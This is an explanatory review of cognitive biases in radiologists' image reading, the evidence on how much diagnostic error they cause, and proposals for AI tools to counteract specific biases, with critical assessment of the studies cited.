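# Cognitive biases in radiology and whether AI can counteract them

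## What are cognitive biases in the reading of medical images?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound to look for disease and injury. A radiologist studies the images, compares them with any older ones and writes a report for the doctor who requested the examination. The report is an opinion because, as Brady (2016) points out in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, images only sometimes allow a definite diagnosis. In most cases the patient's history, the earlier imaging and biases the radiologist may not be aware of influence the conclusion.

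A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment that arises from a mental shortcut. Any radiologist will occasionally overlook a fracture, which is an ordinary slip, but one who tends to overlook a second fracture after finding the first is making a systematic error. Because such errors are predictable, researchers can design remedies for them, and since 2018 they have proposed machine-learning tools to counteract many of these biases.

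### Missing a finding and misreading it

Radiologists make a perceptual error when they don't notice an abnormality that is visible on the image, and an interpretive error when they notice it but give it the wrong meaning. According to Brady, perceptual errors are more common. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both. In the perceptual error, the radiologist on call reported a fracture in a neck vertebra of a 48-year-old man who had fallen two metres, but missed another in the same vertebra. In the interpretive error, a radiologist saw a calcified nodule at the top of the right lung of a 67-year-old woman who was coughing up blood, and mistook it for an aneurysm (a ballooning artery).

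Many authors call interpretive errors "cognitive errors". The term can mislead by suggesting that bias affects only interpretation, because bias can also stop a reader from seeing a finding at all. Many interpretive errors also involve no bias. Onder and colleagues describe a trainee who misread the arteries in a patient's leg because he did not know a rare anatomical variant.

### Fast and slow thinking

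Most radiologists who write about bias draw on the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in 1974 that people make judgments using heuristics, quick rules of thumb that need little information and usually work. The theory that grew out of this work divides thinking into type 1, which is fast, intuitive and largely unconscious, and type 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. In *Bias in Radiology*, Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury (2018) compare two trainees reading the same abdominal CT. A first-year resident works through a mental checklist of structures, such as the lung bases, liver and spleen, and takes 45 minutes to an hour. A fourth-year resident on an evening shift, who has absorbed the checklist, takes 5 to 10 minutes.

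Fast thinking works well for reading medical images. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities with around 70% accuracy in 200 milliseconds. In the usual account, radiologists use fast, type 1 thinking to reach a possible diagnosis and slower, type 2 thinking to check it. Bias causes errors when they skip the check or let the first diagnosis influence it.

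A 2026 narrative review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do, and that interventions aimed only at removing bias have had inconsistent benefits. The evidence therefore does not support blaming errors on haste alone or expecting that slowing down would prevent them all.

A mental shortcut, or heuristic, can also be the right method. *Clarifying the muddle*, by the philosophers Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), describes a scan with tracer uptake in the lymph nodes of the left armpit and above the collarbone, a pattern that suggests spreading cancer. A radiologist who knows that the patient recently had a COVID-19 vaccine on that side will also consider harmless inflammation, and can look for evidence to tell the two apart. In their view, a heuristic is reliable when disease follows stable patterns, the information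 is accurate and unusual cases are rare. When those conditions don't hold, the same heuristic produces errors.

### One examination, from request to report

*Spectrum of Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) arranges the biases by the stage of reading at which each tends to appear. One of Brady's examples lets us follow the stages in a single patient. A clinician orders a CT scan and writes "young patient with palpable mass, probable Crohn's disease" (a chronic inflammation of the bowel).

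Framing bias means reaching different conclusions from the same image and the same facts because the clinician worded the question differently. Brady worries that a request describing a young patient with suspected Crohn's disease will lead the radiologist to attribute a bowel mass to Crohn's and discount cancer. If the clinician had added a relevant fact, such as ten years of proven Crohn's disease, changing the diagnosis would be a sensible use of evidence. The word "young" can lead to attribution bias, which is explaining findings by a stereotype of the patient. An urgency label can also influence the reading. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology*, a news article by the Radiological Society of North America on the work of Yoon and colleagues, gives the example of an emergency scan marked critical, which raises the radiologist's suspicion of acute disease.

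Premature closure means accepting a preliminary diagnosis as final before considering reasonable alternatives. For example, a radiologist who sees a thickened stretch of bowel might immediately settle on Crohn's disease without drawing up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. This is premature closure even if nothing on the scan contradicts Crohn's. Onder and colleagues report the case of a 52-year-old man with stomach cancer whose CT showed a thickened abdominal lining. The radiologist concluded that the cancer had spread there, but a feeding tube, visible on the same scan, had slipped out of the bowel and its contents had inflamed the lining.

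Other biases at this stage need less explanation:

- Availability bias is judging a diagnosis probable because examples come easily to mind. Busby and colleagues tell of a radiologist who had just lectured on teratomas, a kind of tumour, and diagnosed one in a six-year-old girl with a burst appendix.
- Satisfaction of search is missing further abnormalities after finding one.
- Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something plainly visible because it is unexpected and attention is elsewhere. In an experiment that Brady recounts, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

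Satisfaction of report, also called alliterative bias, is the tendency to repeat the conclusion of an earlier report. Onder and colleagues describe a man with a history of cancer of the larynx whose follow-up reports repeatedly listed scarring at the tops of the lungs. Radiologists relied on those reports and kept missing a nodule of lung cancer growing inside the scar until it was large.

Anchoring is failing to revise a first impression enough when later information contradicts it. Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence for a diagnosis already held over evidence against it. The two often occur together, but a case from Onder and colleagues shows the difference. A ten-year-old girl arrived after an accident with severe head trauma and a collapsed left lung, and the radiologist diagnosed a torn airway. A clinician then phoned to say that inserting the breathing tube had been difficult,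 and asked whether a blocked airway could explain the collapse. The radiologist showed anchoring when he rejected the idea without thinking. He showed confirmation bias when he later read that such tears usually come with severe chest injuries, which the girl did not have, and looked for exceptional cases that would fit his diagnosis. By the second day the lung was filling with air almost normally, and a tear had become unlikely.

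Radiologists who read images with the help of software can show automation bias, which means following the computer's output against better evidence of their own, or missing what it fails to flag. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical busy screening session in which a radiologist signs off a mammogram as negative because the AI tool marked nothing, and so misses a small mass. Hindsight bias is the tendency to underrate how hard a diagnosis was once the outcome is known. It cannot cause the original misreading, but it distorts how colleagues, expert witnesses and juries judge that misreading.

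### The toddler with leg pain

Busby and colleagues' best-known example is a 17-month-old girl who had had leg pain on and off for six weeks. For the past month she had been unable to walk and had gone back to crawling. An X-ray showed a reaction along the surface of the upper left shinbone, which the radiologist found suspicious for cancer. The X-ray also showed a small calcified fragment beside the lower end of the thighbone. A fragment there can be a classic metaphyseal lesion, an injury that raises concern about abuse. The radiologist described the fragment as probably a normal developmental variant and recommended an MRI.

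The MRI showed enhancement along the surface of the same part of the shinbone. The marrow of the thighbone looked normal, and this reassured the radiologist that the fragment was a harmless variant and not the result of trauma. A CT-guided biopsy of the shinbone then showed a healing fracture.

Busby and colleagues classify the case as anchoring made worse by confirmation bias, because the radiologist kept pursuing imaging and a procedure that would support the first diagnosis of malignancy. Premature closure fits less well, since the radiologist had considered injury and set it aside. The error was not perceptual, because the report included both findings.

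The label still deserves some caution, because a biopsy can refute a suspicion of cancer as well as confirm it, and here it refuted it. Any bias was in the choice of what to pursue. The radiologist followed up the possibility of cancer twice, while the possibility of injury rested on one reassuring detail. If the biopsy had found a tumour, the same sequence of X-ray, MRI and biopsy would look thorough.

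Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much knowing the outcome affects such verdicts. They gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of biases to identify. The physicians found an average of 3.45 biases per case when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.75 when it implied a correct one. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0.000 and 0.044. Case reports like the toddler's help explain what a bias would look like, but they are weak evidence that one occurred.

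### Overlapping labels and the strict definition

Part of the disagreement arises because the categories overlap. Busby and colleagues describe a 17-year-old boy with an unexplained fever whose chest CT showed pneumonia. Antibiotics did not help, and a second look at the images revealed eroded ribs and led to a diagnosis of tuberculosis. They attribute the missed rib erosion to satisfaction of search and the failure to consider tuberculosis to premature closure, but settling on pneumonia would explain both errors.

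Repeating an old report is classified even less consistently. The online reference Radiopaedia classes it as a type of confirmation bias. *Why we still miss breast cancers* treats reliance on previous reports as a frequent source of anchoring. RSNA describes much the same thing as the "bandwagon effect" or "diagnostic momentum", and uses "alliterative bias" for the pull of earlier information that sounds similar to the correct diagnosis. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* groups anchoring and confirmation bias together as a "fixed mindset". Two experiments on "anchoring" may therefore have tested different things, and the set-up of each is a better guide to what it tested than the name of the bias.

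Psychologists define cognitive bias more narrowly than radiologists use the term. In Amoretti and Lalumera's summary, it is a process that systematically departs from the norms of logic or statistics. It is predictable and unconscious, affects experts as well as novices, and persists in people who know about it. David Larson, a Stanford radiologist who wrote a commentary on the paper by Yoon and colleagues, told RSNA that not all the phenomena in the paper necessarily meet the strict definition, though all are worth highlighting. He named inattentional blindness, satisfaction of search and anchoring as the ones that research has clearly shown to affect radiologists.

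The strict definition would seem to exclude "scout neglect" (ignoring the preliminary image taken before a scan), which looks more like a skipped step than a distorted judgment. It would also seem to exclude inattentional blindness, which is a limit of attention. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reserves that term for failing to notice an object that is entirely unexpected and unrelated to the viewer's task. Radiologists train to look for incidental findings, so a missed nodule at the edge of a scan often does not qualify, even if the miss harms the patient.

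### Advice for avoiding the biases

For each of ten biases, Busby and colleagues offer a remedy and a question for radiologists to ask themselves before signing a report.

| Bias | Advice from Busby and colleagues | Question before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Gather the clinical data first; try to disprove the initial diagnosis; seek a second opinion | What else could this be? |
| Confirmation bias | Re-examine the evidence, especially whatever supports a rival diagnosis | Which clinical facts do not fit? |
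| Availability | Check one's own rate of diagnosis against the known frequency of the disease | Which recent cases might be influencing this one? |
| Satisfaction of report | Form an impression before opening the earlier report | What would the old images suggest without the old report? |
| Framing | Read the images before the history; consult the full record if the history changes the diagnosis | Would a different history change the diagnosis? |
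| Attribution | Read the images before the history | Would the diagnosis stand without the patient's demographic details? |
| Satisfaction of search | Use a checklist; begin a second search after the first finding | Are both searches complete? |
| Premature closure | Start with a broad differential diagnosis and narrow it | Is there enough information for a final diagnosis? |
| Inattentional blindness | Learn one's blind spots, including the edges and the first and last images | Did the search cover the blind spots? |
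| Hindsight | Try to understand the colleague's perspective before judging | How could anyone have reached the same wrong conclusion? |

Some of this advice conflicts. To avoid anchoring, radiologists should wait for the clinical data before settling on a diagnosis. But to avoid framing, they should look at the images before reading the history, and this makes anchoring more likely. A careful reader can reconcile the two by treating the first look as provisional, but that takes discipline that is hard to maintain on a busy shift. Brady is sceptical of such remedies in general, noting that experiments with debiasing procedures in other medical specialties failed to reduce diagnostic error.

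### How researchers measure reading

The standard experiment is the reader study, in which several radiologists interpret the same cases under different conditions, such as with and without a computer aid. The researchers need an independent source for the right answers, such as a tissue sample. Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* that a second radiologist's agreement is not enough, because both readers may make the same mistake.

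In a toy study, a reader gives each of eight scans a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The four abnormal scans get 90, 80, 60 and 40, and the four normal ones get 70, 50, 30 and 20. The decision threshold is the lowest score at which the reader reports a finding. With a threshold of 60, the reader catches three of the four abnormal scans and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 40, the reader catches all four and raises two false alarms. Lowering the threshold makes the reader more willing to report findings but doesn't change their ability to tell the scans apart.

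The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) area measures that ability across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal scan scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, and the abnormal scan scores higher in 13 of them, so the area is 13/16, or about 0.81. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If a computer aid leads the reader to raise the score of the overlooked scan from 40 to 80 and changes nothing else, the abnormal scan scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs and the area rises to about 0.94. At the threshold of 60, the reader now finds all four abnormal scans, still with only one false alarm.

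That is a gain in accuracy, which could occur without any change in a bias. The aid might have supplied knowledge the reader lacked or pointed to a spot the reader had not looked at. To measure framing bias, researchers would have to vary the frame. They could show some readers the scan with "probable Crohn's disease" on the request and others the same scan with a neutral request, then compare how often each group reports cancer.

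## How much diagnostic error in radiology do these biases cause?

Nobody has established what share of radiologists' errors comes from cognitive bias. Researchers know fairly well how often radiologists make errors, and roughly how many of those errors are missed findings. Some reviews attribute 74% of errors to biases, but this figure probably comes from a study of a different specialty that measured something broader than bias.

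### What the error rates count

In 1959 L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist, reported that experienced readers missed about 30% of the chest X-rays that showed disease and saw disease on about 2% of the normal ones. Busby and colleagues also cite Garland for an error rate of 3 to 4% in everyday practice. Later reviews of routine work have given similar rates. For example, University of Texas researchers reviewed readings from six community hospitals and found a mean rate of 4.4%.

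The 30% and the 3 to 4% are compatible because they have different denominators. Garland illustrated this with 100 films, 10 of which show disease. A reader who misses three of those 10 and wrongly reports disease on two of the 90 normal films makes five errors in 100 films, or 5%. But the purpose of reading the films is to find the 10 patients with disease, and the reader missed three of them, or 30%.

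The everyday error rate depends on how many patients are ill. A reader who misses 30% of abnormal films and wrongly reports disease on 2% of normal ones will make between three and four errors per 100 films if 5% of the films are abnormal, and 16 per 100 if half of them are. The 32% that Busby and colleagues quote from Garland adds the 30% of abnormal films that were missed to the 2% of normal films that were misreported, so it is not a percentage of any one group of films.

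Authors often overlook these denominators. Conti and colleagues put the error rate of practising radiologists at 3 to 6%, and at 31 to 37% in cross-sectional imaging such as CT. The higher range comes from a 2008 study of abdominal CT in cancer patients, whose scans are much more likely than average to contain an abnormality that could be missed. Brady lists this range as the proportion of scans on which interpretations disagreed, which is a looser measure than error.

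A disagreement between two readings of a scan doesn't show which was wrong. At Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. Colleagues had first read half of the scans, and the three had read the other half. According to Brady, the three radiologists had major disagreements with a colleague's reading 26% of the time and with their own earlier reading 32% of the time.

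Bruno, Walker and Abujudeh (2015), in *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes*, conclude that the prevalence of radiologists' errors appears unchanged since researchers first estimated it in the 1960s. CT and MRI came into use during that period.

### Missed findings and misread findings

The usual estimate is that about 70% of radiologists' errors are perceptual. Brady gives a range of 60 to 80%, with interpretive errors making up the rest.

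The share of errors that are interpretive is not the share caused by bias, since bias can also lead to missed findings and many misreadings involve no bias. Some missed findings have no evident explanation. Medality's *Research and Classification of Errors*, a recorded lecture by the radiologist Michael Bruno, includes an X-ray of a child who had swallowed a coin. The request read "swallowed coin", so any biased expectation should have helped the radiologist find it. The coin was also easy to see, yet a very skilled paediatric radiologist missed it twice and later could not understand how.

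### Kim and Mansfield's delayed diagnoses

*Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014) is the most detailed attempt to sort radiology errors by cause. Kim and Mansfield, radiologists at US military hospitals, collected 656 examinations from July 2002 to January 2010 on which a diagnosis had been missed and later corrected. Two radiologists reviewed each examination and classified its errors under 12 categories. They could assign more than one category to a case, and counted 1,269 errors in total. Health Imaging's *Delayed diagnoses in radiology unrecognized due to multiple errors* reports that the correct diagnosis came an average of 251 days after the first misreading, and 4,611 days, or more than 12 years, in the longest case.

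Many examinations received several labels, so the published percentages are shares of labels. The right-hand column below gives approximate shares of examinations, assuming the reviewers never gave the same examination the same label twice. Brady reprints most of the percentages, and the one for lack of knowledge comes from Bruno's lecture.

| Label | Share of the 1,269 labels | Approximate share of the 656 examinations |
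|---|---|---|
| Under-reading (visible abnormality not reported) | 42% | 81% |
| Satisfaction of search | 22% | 43% |
| Faulty reasoning (abnormality seen but put down to the wrong cause) | 9% | 17% |
| Abnormality outside the area of interest | 7% | 14% |
| Satisfaction of report | 6% | 12% |
| Failure to consult earlier images | 5% | 10% |
| Lack of knowledge | 3% | 6% |
| Inaccurate or incomplete clinical history | 2% | 4% |

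Under-reading and satisfaction of search together come to about 124% of the examinations. On the same assumption, the reviewers must have given both labels to at least 150 or so examinations. More than half of the examinations labelled as satisfaction of search were therefore also labelled as under-reading, meaning a failure to report something visible. Bruno adds that 67% of all the cases had more than one type of error, and that when there was only one, it was almost always under-reading.

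Busby and colleagues conclude more than these data support. They take the 22% as evidence that satisfaction of search is the most common cognitive bias in diagnostic radiology. They also cite the 7% for abnormalities outside the area of interest as the frequency of inattentional blindness, although that category is based on where the abnormality was, not why the reader missed it. Bruno doubts that even "satisfaction of search" is an accurate name, because eye-tracking research suggests that readers keep searching after the first finding.

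The cases in the collection came from difficult-case conferences and an author's own files, according to Brice (2010) in *To err is human; analysis finds radiologists very human*, a report on an early presentation of the work. Bruno describes the method as not very systematic, with the radiologists filing a case whenever they became aware of one. Conferences tend to favour instructive mistakes. Every case was a missed diagnosis that someone later made, so the collection could not include false alarms or errors that nobody discovered. The 22% and 6% describe this set of cases and may be far from the proportions in everyday work.

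The paper's title refers to its other main finding, that radiologists often missed the same diagnosis again. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that this happened in 196 of the 656 cases, or 30%. Of these repeat misses, 118 were on plain X-rays and 46 on CT.

Radiologists missed 196 diagnoses again on a later scan, but the reviewers attributed only about 76 errors to satisfaction of report, in which an earlier report leads a radiologist to repeat its mistake. Even if all of those errors were repeated misses, they would account for fewer than half of the 196. A small or faint abnormality is also hard to see the second time, whatever the earlier report concluded. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the later scan to some radiologists with the old report and to others without it.

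### Where the 74% comes from

Chen, Gandomkar and Reed (2023) write in the abstract of *Investigating the impact of cognitive biases in radiologists' image interpretation* that cognitive biases "account for 74 % of all image interpretation errors". The abstract gives no source for this figure.

The same percentage appears in a much older, well-known study, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*. They examined 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, doctors who treat adult illness without surgery. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where possible and listed everything that seemed to have contributed to each error.

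They found cognitive factors in 74 of the 100 cases and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65. Seven cases involved no fault, so the other 93 must have had at least one kind of factor. That means 46 cases had both (74 + 65 − 93) and 28 had cognitive factors alone.

"Cognitive factors" is also a much wider category than cognitive bias. Graber and colleagues included faulty perception and misjudging the importance of a finding, and they listed errors from the use of heuristics as one common cause among several. Premature closure was the most common cause, which supports calling it a frequent problem among internists, but the researchers did not conclude that bias caused 74% of the errors.

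If Chen and colleagues took their figure from this study, they turned factors that contributed to an error into biases that account for it, internal medicine cases into image readings, and a collection of 100 serious errors into all errors. The study is the most likely source because the numbers match, but this is an inference. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a report of a randomised trial, uses the same research more carefully, stating that cognitive factors contribute to up to 75% of errors in internal medicine.

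Conti and colleagues give the figure in another form in their 2026 article on breast imaging. They write that cognitive errors are the largest group of diagnostic mistakes, "reaching up to 74% in some imaging modalities", but don't name the modalities. By cognitive errors they mean misinterpretations of abnormalities that the radiologist detected. Their claim conflicts with the usual estimate that such errors make up 20 to 40% of the total. They cite Brady, who gives that estimate.

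Their source for the 74% is a 2024 paper by Tejani and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. According to RSNA's *Reducing the Risk of AI Bias Starts with Knowing Where to Look*, that paper deals with bias in AI systems, such as models that perform worse at some hospitals, so it is unlikely to contain an original count of radiologists' mistakes. They cite Chen and colleagues for several other statements but not for this figure, and their references don't include Graber's study.

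The recent radiology literature contains two versions of the 74% figure. They measure different things, and no citation links them. They should not count as two pieces of evidence, and neither gives a usable estimate for radiology.

### Why reviews of errors cannot establish a bias

Kim and Mansfield's labels and Graber's factors both depend on someone looking back at a mistake and deciding what the doctor was thinking, a problem that a better citation would not solve.

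Hindsight bias can inflate counts of diagnostic error, because reviewers know how each case ended. According to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, everyone who reviews diagnostic errors is subject to this bias. In a 1993 study that Brady lists, radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women in whom a later mammogram had revealed a breast cancer too small to feel. They found evidence of cancer in 41% of cases when they read the earlier images blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later finding. Knowing the outcome can therefore nearly double the number of apparent misses.

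The experiment by Zwaan and colleagues showed that the same knowledge affects the choice of label. The physicians in it belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine and probably knew the list of biases better than most doctors, so unfamiliarity with the terms is a poor explanation for their wide disagreement.

Reviewers also have to infer the radiologist's thinking from a report that records conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. A report that mentions one fracture and omits another would look the same whether the radiologist had stopped searching, had looked at the second fracture without recognising it, or had seen it and dismissed it as an old injury. Only the first of these explanations fits Kim and Mansfield's definition of satisfaction of search.

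One of Kim and Mansfield's cases shows that a single miss can fit several error labels. A patient with pain in the side had a CT scan to look for kidney stones, and the radiologist correctly reported that there were none. But the radiologist missed a subtle abnormality in a muscle beside the spine, which had grown much larger a month later and turned out to be a rare cancer. Kim and Mansfield classified the miss as under-reading and as an abnormality in an unexpected location. Another reviewer could just as reasonably call it framing bias, because the scan was requested only to look for stones. The images and report can't show which label is correct, and counting every label would count one missed tumour as three errors.

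These reviews also include only cases that went wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether a bias contributed to the errors. Suppose radiologists had considered just one diagnosis in 60 out of 100 errors. This would point towards premature closure if they had done the same in only 20 out of 100 correct readings, but not if they had done it in 60. Neither Kim and Mansfield nor Graber and colleagues had a comparison group of correct diagnoses.

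Gaps in knowledge are especially hard to tell apart from bias. A doctor who has never heard of a disease will leave it off the list of possibilities, and to a reviewer this looks the same as premature closure. Graber and colleagues found that faulty knowledge was uncommon, and Bruno takes the 3% in Kim and Mansfield's data to mean that further education would not reduce errors much. Norman (2016), a review of the causes of error in clinical reasoning, reports that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Norman also worked on Zwaan's study, and the review covers medicine in general, where fewer errors come from failing to see something than in radiology. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge hardly matters.

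Estimates vary widely, as these problems would suggest. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* summarises an earlier review of 20 studies of doctors. In the three studies that covered the most biases, the reported frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8% and that of availability bias from 7.8% to 75.6%. According to *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, doctors asked about their own mistakes attributed up to 30% of them to cognitive causes in emergency medicine and 42% in internal medicine.

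In experiments, researchers control what each reader sees and compare the results, so they don't have to guess what a reader was thinking. Norman accepts that researchers can induce biases this way, availability bias in particular, but considers it unproven that these biases cause many errors in practice. In radiology, Chen and colleagues, whose abstract opens with the 74% figure, searched for research published between 2012 and 2022 on how biases affect the reading of medical images. The 24 publications they included had mixed results.

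## How is AI supposed to counteract each bias, and what would test it?

Researchers have proposed software to counteract these biases without knowing how much error the biases cause. In *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (2018), Gichoya, Nuthakki and colleagues matched each of the ten biases on Busby and colleagues' list with uses of machine learning. They also argue that claims that AI already outperforms radiologists lack phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

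One proposal relies on "cognitive fit", the theory that people solve problems more consistently when the way a problem is presented suits the task. Under this proposal, developers should learn how radiologists think and where they go wrong, and build tools for those points. By contrast, the makers of early computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on an image, trained it to do what radiologists already do well.

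| Bias | Uses of machine learning that Gichoya and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Check the clinical information on the request; gather more data, such as genomics; show similar past cases when the machine's diagnosis differs sharply |
| Confirmation bias | Show relevant evidence from the patient's chart; present alternative diagnoses |
| Availability | Track what each radiologist reads and generate lessons on how common diseases are; report pathology results back |
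| Satisfaction of report | Judge whether the disease has changed and check that the new report reflects it; warn of relevant earlier scans the radiologist has not opened |
| Framing | Compile the clinical history in a more relevant form; arrange old and new images to suit the radiologist's search pattern |
| Attribution | Present relevant clinical information |
| Satisfaction of search | Learn the radiologist's blind spots and act as a second check; supply checklists |
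| Premature closure | Provide a differential diagnosis; search for similar cases |
| Inattentional blindness | Learn the radiologist's blind spots and build them into the workflow |
| Hindsight | Catch misses and notify the radiologist; turn good catches and misses into teaching cases |

The same few tools are proposed for several biases. Image search is meant to counter anchoring and premature closure, and clinical information from outside the image is meant to counter four of the ten biases. If a hospital installed one of these tools and accuracy rose, it could not tell from the rise which biases had weakened, if any.

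Two definitions also changed between the papers. Gichoya and colleagues use "hindsight bias" to mean missing findings on retrospective review, instead of underrating how hard a diagnosis was. Their remedy, software that catches misses, fits the new definition but would not help anyone judge a colleague's old mistake more fairly. Showing people many misses along with the answers might even make fair judgment harder. Their definition of framing bias leaves out the essential part, how the information is presented, so any two radiologists who read the same history differently would count as an example.

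### What the software has to change

To counteract anchoring, the software compares its diagnosis with the radiologist's and shows similar past cases when the two differ sharply. For the toddler with leg pain, it might have retrieved X-rays with the same reaction along the shinbone, some from children with healing fractures. For this to work, the radiologist has to lower the estimated probability of cancer in response to those cases. But an anchored radiologist already underuses new information, and the software would be supplying more of it. It may still work, perhaps because pictures are harder to dismiss than a line of text, but that needs evidence.

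Confirmation bias affects how radiologists search for evidence and how they weigh it. Software can do part of the search by pulling facts from the chart regardless of which diagnosis the radiologist favours, but the radiologist still has to weigh them. In the case of the ten-year-old girl with the collapsed lung, the radiologist had the contrary evidence and dismissed it. A radiologist could also use the same software to find support for a favoured diagnosis faster.

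Anchoring and confirmation bias may therefore need different tools. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) define anchoring by how much weight early information gets, and confirmation bias by how a hypothesis steers the search for evidence and its evaluation. They think fairly simple measures may reduce anchoring, such as pausing before the final decision or considering an alternative reference point. They think confirmation bias often takes more effort to counter, such as deliberately looking for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. By that reasoning, similar past cases would help against anchoring because they supply another reference point, but a tool against confirmation bias would have to pick out the facts that don't fit the favoured diagnosis.

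To counteract framing, the software compiles a history from the patient's record, so that the radiologist's conclusion depends more on the facts and less on the clinician's wording. For the young patient with "probable Crohn's disease", the compiled history might show that no one had confirmed the disease. But the summary can also frame the case, because if three earlier notes repeat the clinician's suspicion and the software copies all three, it reinforces the original framing.

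AI has the simplest mechanism for countering premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis too early. Before the radiologist signs the report, the AI lists possible diagnoses, such as cancer and tuberculosis alongside Crohn's disease, and the radiologist compares each with the scan. This works only if the radiologist considers the diagnoses listed. A list could also raise accuracy by naming a disease the radiologist has never heard of, which would fill a gap in knowledge without changing the habit.

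### The experiment in the same paper

Gichoya and colleagues also ran an experiment, but it did not test any row of their table. Nineteen volunteers from a journal club looked at chest X-rays and decided whether each showed pneumonia. CheXNet, a deep-learning model from Stanford, judged the same images. A reader gained a point for being right when CheXNet was wrong, lost one for being wrong when it was right, and scored nothing when both were right or both were wrong.

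Over 607 readings of 368 images, the readers matched the reference answers 53.26% of the time and the machine 50.75%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no question. The reference answers came from software that extracted diagnoses from written reports. Gichoya and colleagues criticise this method as error-prone in the same paper, so the scores are weak evidence of anyone's skill. The main text describes all 19 readers as radiologists, but the appendix has separate categories for non-radiologists and non-doctors.

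In an experiment by Gichoya and colleagues, readers saw the AI's answer only after giving their own and never saw the same image twice, so the AI could not help them with the image they were reading. Gichoya and colleagues report that scores improved by 6 to 8% after readers saw the AI's results. They describe no comparison group that went without those results, so practice alone could explain the gain. They also did nothing to induce a bias, so the experiment could not have detected a reduction in one.

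### Where other proposals agree and disagree

Health Imaging summarises a paper in which Cindy Lee of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues suggest quality-improvement projects for five biases. For framing, they suggest a display similar to Gichoya's, which would show radiologists the patient's history from both the medical record and the image archive. They would also have technologists question patients directly, which could add facts missing from the record. For availability bias, they suggest showing radiologists how common each disease is and how their own rates compare with national ones. Their example of this bias is a radiologist who was sued over a missed breast tumour and now recalls too many women for further tests.

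For premature closure, Lee and colleagues propose a tool that generates likely diagnoses from the radiologist's description of the abnormality. In their example, a radiologist may assume that a new lung mass in a patient with colon cancer has spread from the colon when it is a separate lung cancer. However, a radiologist who has already decided that the mass is a metastasis may describe it like one, which could skew the tool's list. Image search avoids this problem because it does not rely on the description. For anchoring, Lee and colleagues recommend steps that involve no software, which are avoiding early guesses, seeking second opinions and reconsidering the diagnosis when the patient does not respond to treatment as expected.

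Dayanandan and Lall (2025), in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches*, propose a system that leads a doctor through a chest X-ray region by region, from the airway to the lungs, heart and diaphragm. It is meant to reduce inattentional blindness and the failure to report visible abnormalities. They evaluated it by interviewing 16 clinicians and showing them mock-ups. The clinicians included surgeons, general physicians and a psychiatrist, but none was listed as a radiologist. An emergency physician said he would rather look at the X-ray directly but would prefer this method if he had to use a computer. The interviews help show whether doctors would accept the system, but they did not measure how many abnormalities it helped them find.

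Conti and colleagues are less optimistic. They think AI could reduce availability bias, premature closure, satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness, among others. But they warn that it may worsen anchoring and confirmation bias if radiologists trust its suggestions too readily, and framing bias if developers train it on skewed clinical data.

They sort these effects into "evidence-based" and "theoretical" groups. The groups reflect the evidence for AI's influence on a bias, not for the bias itself, so satisfaction of search is in the theoretical group although Larson considers it clearly established in radiologists. Even in the evidence-based group, they write that AI "may" amplify confirmation bias and "might" help with premature closure, so "evidence-based" overstates what anyone has shown.

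Conti and colleagues seem to contradict Gichoya and colleagues on anchoring because the two groups describe different moments. Gichoya's software responds to a diagnosis the radiologist has already made. In one of Conti's examples, the software's output becomes the anchor. The radiologist sees a low malignancy score from the AI tool, drops an initial concern about a lesion's spiky edges and reports it as probably benign, and a biopsy later finds cancer.

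Radiologists can avoid this by reading the images before they see the AI's marks. According to Conti and colleagues, this order helps them catch more abnormalities but takes longer and can lead to more false alarms. Showing the marks during the first reading saves time and can improve accuracy on both abnormal and normal cases, but radiologists then don't form an independent first opinion.

The disagreement over attribution bias is harder to resolve. Gichoya and colleagues want to give the radiologist more clinical information. Conti and colleagues expect AI to help because it uses only the current image, not the patient's history. A tool built on Conti and colleagues' idea would therefore leave out information that Gichoya and colleagues want to provide.

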